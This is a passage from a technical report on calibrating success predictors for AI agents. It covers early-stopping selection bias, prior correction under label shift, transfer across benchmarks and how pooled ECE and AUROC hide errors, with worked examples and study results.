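The rule stopped 2,822 runs. The figures below exclude the other 2,167, which never reached the threshold. For failure predictions, the gap is the stated chance of failure minus the share of stopped runs that actually failed.

| | Success predictions | Failure predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 2,465 | 357 |
| Mean confidence | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Correct | 94.6% | 85.4% |
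| Gap before correction | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| Gap after correction | 0.017 | 0.042 |

Nearly all of the correction's apparent improvement to failure predictions comes from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. It succeeded in every test run in this dataset, so all 25 of its failure predictions were wrong, at a mean confidence of 95.8%. With a true success rate of 100%, the formula sets every chance of failure to zero, which removes those errors. This doesn't help an operator, who wouldn't need a predictor for an agent known never to fail. A perfect record on 500 software issues is also surprising enough to suggest a fault in the dataset's labels.

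Without those 25 runs, the gap for failure predictions is 0.042 before the correction and between 0.042 and 0.045 after it. (The exact figure depends on whether Cao's corrected average includes Gemini 3 Pro.)

The wrong success predictions are also concentrated in one agent, GPT-5 mini, which accounts for 51 of the 132. Without it, the gap is 0.002 before the correction and between 0.002 and 0.004 after it, so the other agents had almost no average error to correct.

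Leaving Gemini 3 Pro aside, three combinations of agent and head still had gaps above 0.10 after the correction:

| Agent | Prediction | Runs stopped | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Success | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Failure | 61 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

For GPT-5 mini, the correction lowered mean confidence from 96.9% to 92.5%, dividing the odds by about 2.6. Only 78.3% of the stopped runs succeeded. Matching that rate would have required dividing the odds by about 9, so the agent's lower success rate explains less than half of the error on the log-odds scale.

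For the two Claude models, the correction moved mean confidence by about half a point. This means the models' odds of success must have been within about a fifth of the training agents' odds, so a wrong base rate can't be the main reason the failure predictions were overconfident.

The less often an agent succeeded, the more often a confident prediction of success was wrong, as Bayes' rule implies. With Gemini 3 Pro excluded, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the error rate of its predictions was −0.71 for success predictions and +0.51 for failure predictions. But knowing the success rate wasn't enough to correct the largest errors.

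### One predictor for two unseen agents

This first test scored each agent with a slightly different predictor, trained on runs from the other nine agents, so differences between agents could have come from the predictors' training. To rule this out, Cao left out two agents at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight, and applied it to both. There are 45 such pairs.

After correction, the median difference between paired agents' gaps was 1.8 percentage points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions. Cao had decided in advance that a median below 5 points would not count as a general problem.

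However, two of the large errors persisted. GPT-5 mini's success predictions were overconfident with all nine partners, by a median of 13.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6's failure predictions were overconfident in all eight pairings with enough data, by a median of 11.1 points. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't meet the criteria for a persistent error. The cause is unknown because Cao didn't examine which features led to the predictor's errors.

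When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, the corrected gap for GPT-5 mini grew from 11.3 to 17.0 points, so stated confidence rose faster than the actual success rate. The highest threshold left only 26 to 142 stopped runs per pairing, but the gap grew at every step. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap shrank from 13.7 points at 0.90 to 11.1 at 0.95.

Cao corrected the probabilities only after using the uncorrected ones to decide which runs to stop. An operator would more naturally correct them first and then apply the threshold. For GPT-5 mini, a corrected probability of 0.95 corresponds to an uncorrected one of about 0.98, and the result at 0.975 suggests that correcting first wouldn't have solved the problem.

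### Why selecting runs by a stopping rule matters

A predictor can be well calibrated over all the steps of a run and still be overconfident at the step where it stops the run. Its output fluctuates from step to step, and the stopping rule ends the run at the first output that is high enough. Some outputs are that high only by chance, and a long run has more steps at which this can happen.

In the running example, suppose the operator checks every run ten times, and at each check the predictor has a 5% chance of mistaking a mixed signal for a good one. Per 1,000 runs in environment A, the signal then looks good at 5,000 checks where it is good and at about 150 where it is mixed. Of these checks, 95.5% are on runs that succeed, so a predictor calibrated on all checks outputs 0.955 whenever the signal looks good.

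The operator stops a run the first time its confidence reaches 0.95. All 500 runs with a good signal stop. Of the 300 runs with a mixed signal, 120 also stop, because each has a 40% chance of at least one mistake in ten checks. Only 92.9% of the stopped runs succeed, so confidence when a run stops is 2.6 points too high.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped, good signal | 500 | 200 |
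| Runs stopped, mixed signal | 120 | 120 |
| Stated chance of success, corrected in B | 95.5% | 57% |
| Stopped runs that succeed | 92.9% | 45% |

In B the error is 12 points, although label shift holds exactly and the operator used the true success rates. The error comes from the calibration data, not the formula. If the operator had calibrated the predictor on the stopped runs in A, the predictor would have output 0.929 there, and the same correction would have given the right answer, 0.45. The calibration data should therefore consist of outputs recorded at the moment of stopping.

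Shi and colleagues instead fitted their Platt scaling to every step of the recorded runs. When they set the threshold at 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, 93.9% of success predictions were right. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 83.8% were right for agents built on a model absent from the training data, and 65.6% were right for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. The two Terminal-Bench figures rest on less than 1% of the runs.

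Another early-stopping predictor, from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), shows the same pattern. It compares a run in progress with a few graded runs of the same task. Among runs stopped at a confidence of 0.9 or more, its predictions were right 84% of the time on τ²-bench and 90% on a function-calling benchmark. On simulated medical cases, accuracy was near chance at every threshold, yet a quarter of the runs still reached a confidence of 0.8.

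Selection may not be the only cause there. Gill and colleagues trained their predictor on equal numbers of successes and failures from each task, so its probabilities correspond to a success rate of 50%. On a task where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, prior correction would lower a 90% estimate to 69%. The operator could estimate the new rate from the graded runs that the method already needs, if they sample those runs at random instead of choosing equal numbers of each outcome.

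### The inconclusive test on Terminal-Bench

Cao repeated the audit on 15,889 Terminal-Bench runs by 29 models, all using the same scaffold. Only 33% of the runs succeeded. Cao trained new predictors on these runs, again leaving out one model at a time, so the test doesn't show how a predictor trained on one benchmark performs on the other.

Success predictions were too rare to assess. At the 0.95 threshold, only one of the 29 models had at least 20 of them. They were probably rare partly because confidence in success needs much stronger evidence to reach 0.95 where most runs fail. GPT-5 mini had none even at a threshold of 0.90, so we can't tell from this test whether its error recurs.

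Failure predictions were more common and mostly accurate. Across the 27 models with enough of them, the median size of the corrected gap was 1.0 point. Two individual results show that the correction can help or harm:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, 36 of 45 failure predictions were right. Every stop required a confidence of at least 95%, so the gap before correction was at least 15 points. Correction lowered mean confidence to 86.2% and the gap to 6.2 points.
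- For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all 23 failure predictions were right, so the uncorrected confidence was at most 5 points too low. Correction lowered it to 89.4%, which made the error 10.6 points.

The remaining gap for Claude Opus 4.6 has a wide 95% interval, from −10.9 to +25.6 points, because the 45 runs cover only 14 tasks. The interval includes both zero and gaps larger than the one on SWE-bench Verified.

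### Moving a calibrator from one benchmark to another

Zhang and colleagues' tests more closely match the situation of an operator whose tasks change. They trained their 48-feature calibrator, described in the first section, on GPT-4.1's runs on one dataset and used it unchanged on others. They didn't apply prior correction, but their results show how much error it would have had to remove.

The success rates below are rough estimates inferred from the reported errors. If a score hardly varies between runs, its Brier score is about b × (1 − b) plus the square of its calibration gap, where b is the success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average token probability in the final step had a Brier score of 0.561 and an ECE of 0.686. Subtracting 0.686² from 0.561 leaves b × (1 − b) ≈ 0.09, which implies a success rate of about 10%. Where no such score is available, the calibrator's own Brier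 score gives a looser estimate.

| Trained on, used on | Success rates | ECE if trained on the target | ECE after transfer | AUROC if trained on the target | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA | 80%, 70% | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA, StrategyQA | 80%, 80% | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA, GPQA | 80%, 40% | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
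| MMLU-Pro, MATH500 | 85%, 90% | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA | 85%, 80% | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 85%, 10% | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

HotpotQA and StrategyQA test multi-step factual questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro test expert knowledge, and MATH500 tests competition math. The two large calibration errors occur where the success rate drops most. In the last row, the transferred calibrator ranks runs as well as a calibrator trained on the target, but its ECE is 16 times as high.

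Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to different reasoning patterns, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice and Humanity's Last Exam is more open-ended. But the unchanged AUROC suggests that the fall in the success rate was a larger cause. The reverse transfers support this, because the error grew with the gap between the success rates. A calibrator trained on Humanity's Last Exam had an ECE of 0.268 on GPQA, 0.690 on MMLU-Pro and 0.748 on MATH500.

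Label shift doesn't fit these data well, though. On MMLU-Pro, successful and failed runs probably differ by only about ten points in mean confidence. If only their proportions had changed, mean confidence would have fallen from about 85% to about 77% on Humanity's Last Exam. It fell to about 60%, so the runs themselves looked different, and the calibrator's estimates already reflected part of the difficulty. Correcting for a drop in the success rate from 85% to 10% doesn't account for this. It divides the odds by about 51, which would turn 60% into 3%, much closer to the true 10% but too low.

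The calibrator trained on HotpotQA, where the success rate was about 70%, also had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its ECE there was only 0.129. Two calibrators can therefore be trained on datasets with similar success rates, rank the same runs equally well, and still need very different corrections.

Prior correction also can't help when a predictor fails to rank successful runs above failed ones. When Gill and colleagues used their predictor on benchmarks that weren't in its training data, its AUROC fell to or below that of an untrained version.

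### Why temperature scaling stopped near 0.43

Zhang and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the average token probability. They chose one temperature on a validation set by minimizing log loss, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, this lowered ECE only from 0.686 to 0.436. With token probabilities averaged over the whole run, ECE after scaling was 0.433.

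Their appendix doesn't give the formula for applying the temperature. If they divided the log-odds by it, as is standard, no confidence above 50% could fall below 50%. With a success rate of about 10%, ECE would stay at 0.40 or more. The results on GPQA fit this explanation. If about 37% of runs succeed, the lower limit on ECE is 0.13, and the measured values were 0.139 and 0.136. The 48-feature calibrator has an intercept, so it can output low probabilities, and it reached an ECE of 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam when trained on that benchmark.

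### A general calibrator on GAIA

Zhang and colleagues then trained one calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark that requires planning, web searches and other tools. The training data included no GAIA results.

| Calibrator | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, final step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
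| Trained on the other seven datasets | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator had the lowest ECE, which is encouraging for an operator without graded runs. But the calibrator trained on GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC, even though it had at most 165 runs to learn from. The figures imply a success rate of about 35%. Always predicting 35% would give a Brier score of about 0.23, slightly better than the general calibrator's.

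A calibrator could also reach a low ECE on GAIA while barely separating successful runs from failed ones. One trained only on GPQA, where the success rate is similar to GAIA's, had an ECE of 0.134 and an AUROC of just 0.537. Another trained on StrategyQA, where the success rate is near 80%, had an ECE almost as low, at 0.139, so a similar success rate wasn't essential.

### EM remains untested on agents

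No published study appears to have used EM to estimate an agent's success rate from ungraded runs and then used that estimate to correct a success predictor. Cao cites Alexandari and colleagues for the correction but uses the true success rate in the formula, whereas they recommend estimating the rate with EM.

The nearest published work, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), addresses a different problem. It applies the correction of Saerens and colleagues to a language-model system that has to handle conflicting information, and reports calibration error for a range of assumed base rates on two datasets. On both, the error was lowest when the assumed rate matched the true base rate, which was 25% on the first dataset and 11.4% on the second. On the second, where label shift didn't hold, the error stayed high even at the true rate.

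Selection is also a problem when applying EM to an early-stopping predictor, because EM needs an output for every run, including those that never reach the threshold. Suppose an operator ran EM only on the 235 GPT-5 mini runs that stopped with a prediction of success. Every output would be at least 0.95, above the source success rate, so EM would treat every run as evidence of success and its estimate of the success rate would rise to 100%, although 51 of those runs failed. The operator could instead record one head's estimate at the same fixed step in every run, calibrate that head at that step on the source agents, and apply EM to the calibrated estimates.

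## Telling a learned success rate from real foresight

A predictor's calibration error can fall because the predictor has become better at telling which runs will succeed, or because its average confidence has moved closer to the success rate. ECE can't distinguish these cases, because a predictor that outputs the base rate for every run also has an ECE near zero. In the running example, an operator who moves the predictor from environment A to environment B could repair it in two ways:

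| Outputs in B for good, mixed and bad signals | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.80, 0.40 (no repair) | 0.432 | 0.825 | 0.314 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 (base rate for every run) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.04 (prior correction) | 0 | 0.825 | 0.115 |

On a small test set, the constant even looks better calibrated. With 100 runs from B, chance alone gives the constant an ECE of about 0.03 and the corrected predictor about 0.05. The corrected predictor's ECE is higher because it splits the runs into three smaller, noisier groups. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that every calibration measure known before it had the same flaw, in that always predicting the base rate could score better than giving honest, informative probabilities.

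### Uniform and informative shifts

A change in confidence is uniform if it affects successful and failed runs equally, and informative if it lowers confidence more on the failed ones. Prior correction is uniform on the log-odds scale. It shifts every run's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't change AUROC. It lowers mean confidence in B by 43.2 percentage points on both successful and failed runs, but the two drops are equal only because the example is symmetric.

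In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to examine why a new prompt improved calibration. They gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A reviewer built on the same model then read each proposed solution, explored the code without running it, and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. In a variant, the researchers prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

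| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean confidence, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary to bug-finding | 0.42 to 0.30 | 0.66 to 0.53 | 0.37 to 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary to bug-finding | 0.58 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence on successes | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
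| Fall in confidence on failures | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

ECE fell by 0.12 or 0.13 for all three models, though the reasons differed. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's confidence almost equally on successes and failures, so it didn't make GPT better at spotting failures. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates, which takes almost no computation, gave an ECE of 0.01.

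That 0.01 is probably too low to expect in practice. If an operator fitted the scaling on 100 graded tasks and used it on 100 new ones, chance differences in the success rate would typically produce an ECE of about 0.05, which is still far below 0.30. Platt scaling also needs graded tasks, while the bug-finding prompt doesn't.

For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes and AUROC rose, which a uniform shift can't explain. But the evidence is weak, because the differences between these drops had p-values of 0.18 and 0.09, and Gemini had only 22 successes. Even with the bug-finding prompt, all three reviewers had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction of the success rate. Claude came closest, with 0.26 against 0.20.

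In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also found that models' ratings of effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than their confidence did. They asked 12 models to answer questions and then rate several aspects of their own performance from 1 to 10. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7–10 points higher than confidence, but picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

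### Confidence that changes during a run

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. ECE improved from 0.31 at the first checkpoint to 0.21 at the last, but AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Confidence fell by 46 points on runs that went on to succeed and by 38 on runs that failed. An operator who stopped runs because of such a drop would have been at least as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

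Over the same period, GPT's confidence fell from 67% to 47% and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Someone who looked only at ECE would think the later estimates were clearly better.

Deep-research agents show the opposite pattern near the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models that searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the final step, stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85. In correct runs, final confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, while in incorrect runs it was 6 points below.

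This shift is informative, but it is barely visible in the average. About 39% of the runs were correct, so mean confidence rose by only about two points and the signed calibration gap hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute the low early AUROC to agents abandoning one line of search for another, since confidence in an abandoned search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. A research agent can often confirm a candidate answer by reading another page, whereas the code reviewers couldn't run the tests, which may be why their final estimates were much less informative.

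### What a calibration reward teaches

Training can also produce a large uniform shift. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated text environment. At each step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. The reward was 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), as in the Brier score, so stating the true chance of success gave the highest average reward. Training also included a small bonus for how the agent spread its confidence values. The four versions of the training differed in that bonus and in how they weighted successes and failures.

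The reward cut ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. A control version, rewarded only for completing tasks and for stating its confidence in the right format, stayed at 0.429. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and mean confidence also fell toward that rate, from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%. Hathidara concludes that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. The Brier scores after training support this, because their range of 0.044 to 0.054 is almost exactly what constant predictions would have produced.

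The 5.7% figure is lower than the untrained agent's 20.1% success rate per run because it is a share of steps, and each step counts as a success or failure according to the outcome of its run. A successful run ends when the agent completes the task, while a failed one can continue to the limit of 30 steps. If every failed run reached that limit, successful runs must have averaged about seven steps. In 100 runs, about 20 successes would then contribute 145 steps and 80 failures would contribute 2,400, and 145 out of 2,545 is 5.7%.

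An operator therefore has to know which rate a predictor was calibrated to. The odds at 20.1% are about four times the odds at 5.7%, so using one in place of the other in the correction formula makes every prediction's odds wrong by a factor of four. The difference also affected which version of the training looked best:

| Version | Mean confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps | Mean confidence, first three steps | ECE, first three steps |
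|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.5% | 0.419 | 47.7% | 0.277 |
| Standard reward, bonus for staying near 50% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 18.9% | 0.051 |
| Balanced reward, bonus for staying near 50% | 16.3% | 0.114 | 18.3% | 0.054 |
| Standard reward, bonus for varied confidence | 8.5% | 0.054 | 11.0% | 0.116 |
| Balanced reward, bonus for varied confidence | 8.2% | 0.053 | 10.0% | 0.133 |

Nearly every run lasts at least three steps, so the success rate among the first three steps is about 20%. After training, the two versions with the lowest ECE over all steps had the highest ECE at the start of a run, when stopping a bad run would save the most money. They had learned a level of confidence suited to the many late steps of failed runs.

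The better early calibration of the other two may be partly accidental. In the version with the standard reward, the bonus for staying near 50% moves the highest-reward answer from the true chance p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. If p is 5.7%, the agent gets the most reward by stating 18%, which happens to be close to the success rate at the start of a run.

A learned success rate can transfer to new material when the base rate is the same. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a classifier to judge biological hypotheses in two fields and tested it in a third. The classifier stayed well calibrated in the new field but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Half of the hypotheses were true in every field, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would have stayed calibrated if that share had changed.

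### Foresight about tasks and about attempts

Hathidara's agent did learn something besides the base rate from the calibration reward. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and the success rate among the 10% most confident steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. To find the source of this gain, Hathidara separated three reasons confidence might be higher at a step from a successful run than at one from a failed run: the task may be easier, the attempt may be going better, or the steps may come at different points in their runs.

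A step's position strongly predicts whether its run will succeed, because successful runs are short and late steps nearly always belong to failures. A rule that ignores the agent's confidence and scores earlier steps higher had an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, better than the untrained agent's 0.740. The rule was no better than chance over the first three steps, so Hathidara relied mainly on those.

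Between-task AUROC replaces each step's confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent is more confident on tasks where it succeeds more often. Over the first three steps it rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. It was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. Only 15–20 of the 128 test tasks had both a success and a failure, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

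Training also made the agent's knowledge of task difficulty available earlier in a task, in effect by teaching it a separate success rate for each kind of task. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most likely output, its confidence at the first step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in one test. After training, AUROC at the first step, before the agent had received any response from the environment, was between 0.642 and 0.700.

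Such knowledge helps an operator decide which tasks to give to the agent and which to a human. It doesn't help the operator decide whether to abandon one attempt and start another. If an agent solves a task in three of six attempts, an estimate of 50% for each attempt is perfectly calibrated, but its within-task AUROC is 0.5.

The one sign of foresight about individual attempts came from TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Hathidara couldn't tell whether the calibration reward caused the increase, because training also made the agent state its confidence in the required format more often.

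Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence after answering need different training targets. The first should match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should reflect whether the particular answer it reached is right. They train models to state both and use the difference to measure what the reasoning revealed.

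A calibration reward can also leave discrimination unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a reward like Hathidara's. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers, and this kind of training can only reinforce values the model produces. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

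### Why confidence moves less than accuracy

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) traces the finding to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977 and reports the same effect in 11 language models.

The main test varies difficulty while keeping the question almost the same. A model is given a person's sex and the age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the 1-year range, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between these two ranges, the true probability rose by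 82 percentage points, while mean confidence rose by only 46.

The effect was much smaller in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When difficulty rose by ten points, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points in the five reasoning models and 7.3 points in the six others. Claude Haiku 3, released in 2024, hardly adjusted its confidence to difficulty. Some models had probably memorized the life tables, but the effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of memorization.

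Their preferred explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated predictor. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. The agent correctly judges whether a task is easy or hard 75% of the time. If a task looks easy, the right confidence is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. If it looks hard, the right confidence is 45%.

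| Tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Easy | 67.5% | 90% | −22.5 points |
| Hard | 52.5% | 30% | +22.5 points |

The agent makes no systematic error on the full mix of tasks, but it becomes overconfident by 22.5 points if the operator moves it to an environment with only hard tasks. Its confidence also no longer distinguishes successes from failures there, because it reflected only difficulty, which no longer varies. AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. Correcting for the fall in the success rate from 60% to 30% lowers the agent's 75% estimates to 46% and its 45% estimates to 19%, although the true chance of success is 30% in both cases.

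Noise of this kind can't fully explain the life-expectancy results, because the question includes the range, which indicates how hard it is. The reasoning models did much better, which suggests that the others made poor use of information they had.

The hard-easy effect can be small in agents. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. All three were overconfident on the easier benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite, by 13, 22 and 38 points. The gaps were only 2–3 points larger on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, so most of the overconfidence was already present on the easier tasks. Success rates were 10–24 points lower on the harder benchmark, and confidence fell by more than 80% as much.

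### Why stated confidence must be calibrated first

Prior correction requires knowing the base rate built into the predictions. For a probe or a separate model fitted to graded runs, this is the share of those runs that succeeded. For an agent's raw stated confidence, the rate is unknown because nobody has fitted that confidence to a particular set of runs.

An operator might use the mean stated confidence as the source rate, as Alexandari and colleagues do with a classifier's predictions in EM. For Kaddour's GPT reviewer, that would mean correcting from 73% to 35%, which divides the odds by five. A stated 90% would become 64%, and a stated 50% would become 17%. The average would be roughly right, but the gap between 64% and 17% would be far too large for a predictor with an AUROC of 0.58. If its scores had only two equally informative levels, that AUROC would correspond to probabilities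 of about 43% and 28%.

Platt scaling on graded runs solves both problems, and the success rate of those runs becomes the source rate. But Gemini's pre-run estimates averaged 99% with an AUROC of 0.53, so calibrating them would do little more than replace them with the base rate.

Even after this step, prior correction may be the wrong adjustment. The table below uses the results of Suvarna and colleagues and treats each model's mean confidence as if it were the model's confidence on every task. The fourth column applies an intercept fitted on the easier benchmark. The last column adds a correction for the lower success rate.

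| Model | Stated confidence on harder benchmark | Actual success rate | With intercept from easier benchmark | With prior correction as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 60% | 48% |
| Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 31% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 23% | 10% |

The intercept alone brings all three models within about two points of the true rate. Prior correction then makes them much too pessimistic, because their stated confidence had already fallen in response to the harder task descriptions. This is close to covariate shift, where a calibrated predictor needs no correction. An operator who knows the new success rate can check for this by comparing that rate with mean calibrated confidence before applying the formula. For Tmax-9B, the success rate is 32% and mean calibrated confidence is 31%, so no correction is needed on average. For the running example in B, they are 20%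 and 63%.

The operator also has to recalibrate whenever the way of asking changes. On the same tasks, with the same success rate, the same Claude model gave a mean confidence of 61% as an ordinary reviewer, 47% when told to look for bugs, and 17% when asked three quarters of the way through a run.

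## Reporting calibration separately by environment difficulty

A success predictor tested in several environments needs a separate ECE and AUROC for each one. If all the runs are combined, both figures can look excellent even when the predictor is wrong in every environment.

### How pooled figures hide errors

Suppose an operator collects 1,000 graded runs from each of environments A and B and calibrates the predictor on all 2,000 together. Of the 700 runs with a good signal, 600 succeed, so the predictor outputs 0.857 for them. It outputs 0.50 for mixed signals and 0.143 for bad ones. These outputs match the success rates in the combined data, so the pooled ECE is 0.

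However, the confidence estimates are wrong within each environment. After a good signal, the chance of success is 96% in A and 60% in B. Mean confidence is 60.7% in A, where the success rate is 80%, and 39.3% in B, where the success rate is 20%. ECE is 0.193 in both, but the errors have opposite signs and cancel when the environments are pooled.

Both errors cost money. At the earlier prices ($10 to finish a run, $40 for a success), the operator finishes a run whenever its stated chance of success is above 25%. In A, the operator therefore stops runs with a bad signal, although 40% of them would succeed, and gives up $1,200 per 1,000 runs. In B, the operator finishes runs with a mixed signal, although only 20% of them succeed, and loses $600 per 1,000 runs.

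Pooling can also make AUROC too high. Suppose a second predictor gives every run its environment's base rate, 0.80 in A and 0.20 in B. Its AUROC is 0.50 within each environment because all runs there get the same score. In the pool, 80% of successes come from A and 80% of failures come from B. A random success therefore scores higher than a random failure in 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.80.

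The table adds a third predictor, which applies prior correction for each environment. The example is symmetric, so each predictor has the same ECE, AUROC and Brier score in A and B.

| Predictor | Pooled ECE | Pooled AUROC | Pooled Brier score | ECE in each | AUROC in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the pool | 0 | 0.825 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.825 |
| Base rate of the environment only | 0 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.500 |
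| Corrected for each environment | 0 | 0.912 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.825 |

Pooled ECE is the same for all three. The first two also have similar pooled AUROCs and Brier scores, although the first separates successes from failures within an environment and the second can't. The third has a higher AUROC in the pool than in either environment, because a success from A is easy to rank above a failure from B.

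The effect can be just as large with real agents. In customer-service tests by Oh and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 completed about 96.5% of telecom tasks and 44.7% of retail tasks. With equal numbers of runs from the two domains, a predictor that knew only the domain would have an AUROC of 0.81. Within any single domain in those tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.685.

Weather forecasters met this problem long ago. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a result Hamill had once published for five-day wind forecasts, which looked far better than experience suggested. To explain such results, the paper uses an imaginary planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather from one day to the next. The best available forecast for each island is its long-run frequency, so a fair score should show no skill.

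They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. As they moved the islands' average temperatures further apart, the pooled scores showed more and more skill. One of these was the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of a constant forecast)

If the two islands have frequencies of 80% and 20%, as in A and B, a forecaster who always gives each island's base rate gets a Brier score of 0.16. Always forecasting 50% on both islands scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.36. Measured against each island's own base rate, the forecaster's skill is zero.

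Hamill and Juras found similar inflation in real forecasts of rain over the United States during 25 winters. The pooled score was about 0.415 on an accuracy measure that the US National Weather Service commonly used. When they divided places into six groups by how often it rained there, scored each group separately, and averaged the results, the score was about 0.28. The pooled score was higher partly because rainier places had better forecasts and counted for more in it.

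### Comparing agents that succeed at different rates

Someone choosing between two agents may prefer the one with the lower ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove that this can simply favor the more accurate one. They assume that two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. They also assume that both models are overconfident in every bin, so that ECE equals the signed gap. If accuracy is a, then

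ECE = a × μ₁ + (1−a) × μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

The factor in the last brackets can't be negative, so higher accuracy can't increase ECE and normally lowers it, even though the model expresses confidence exactly as before.

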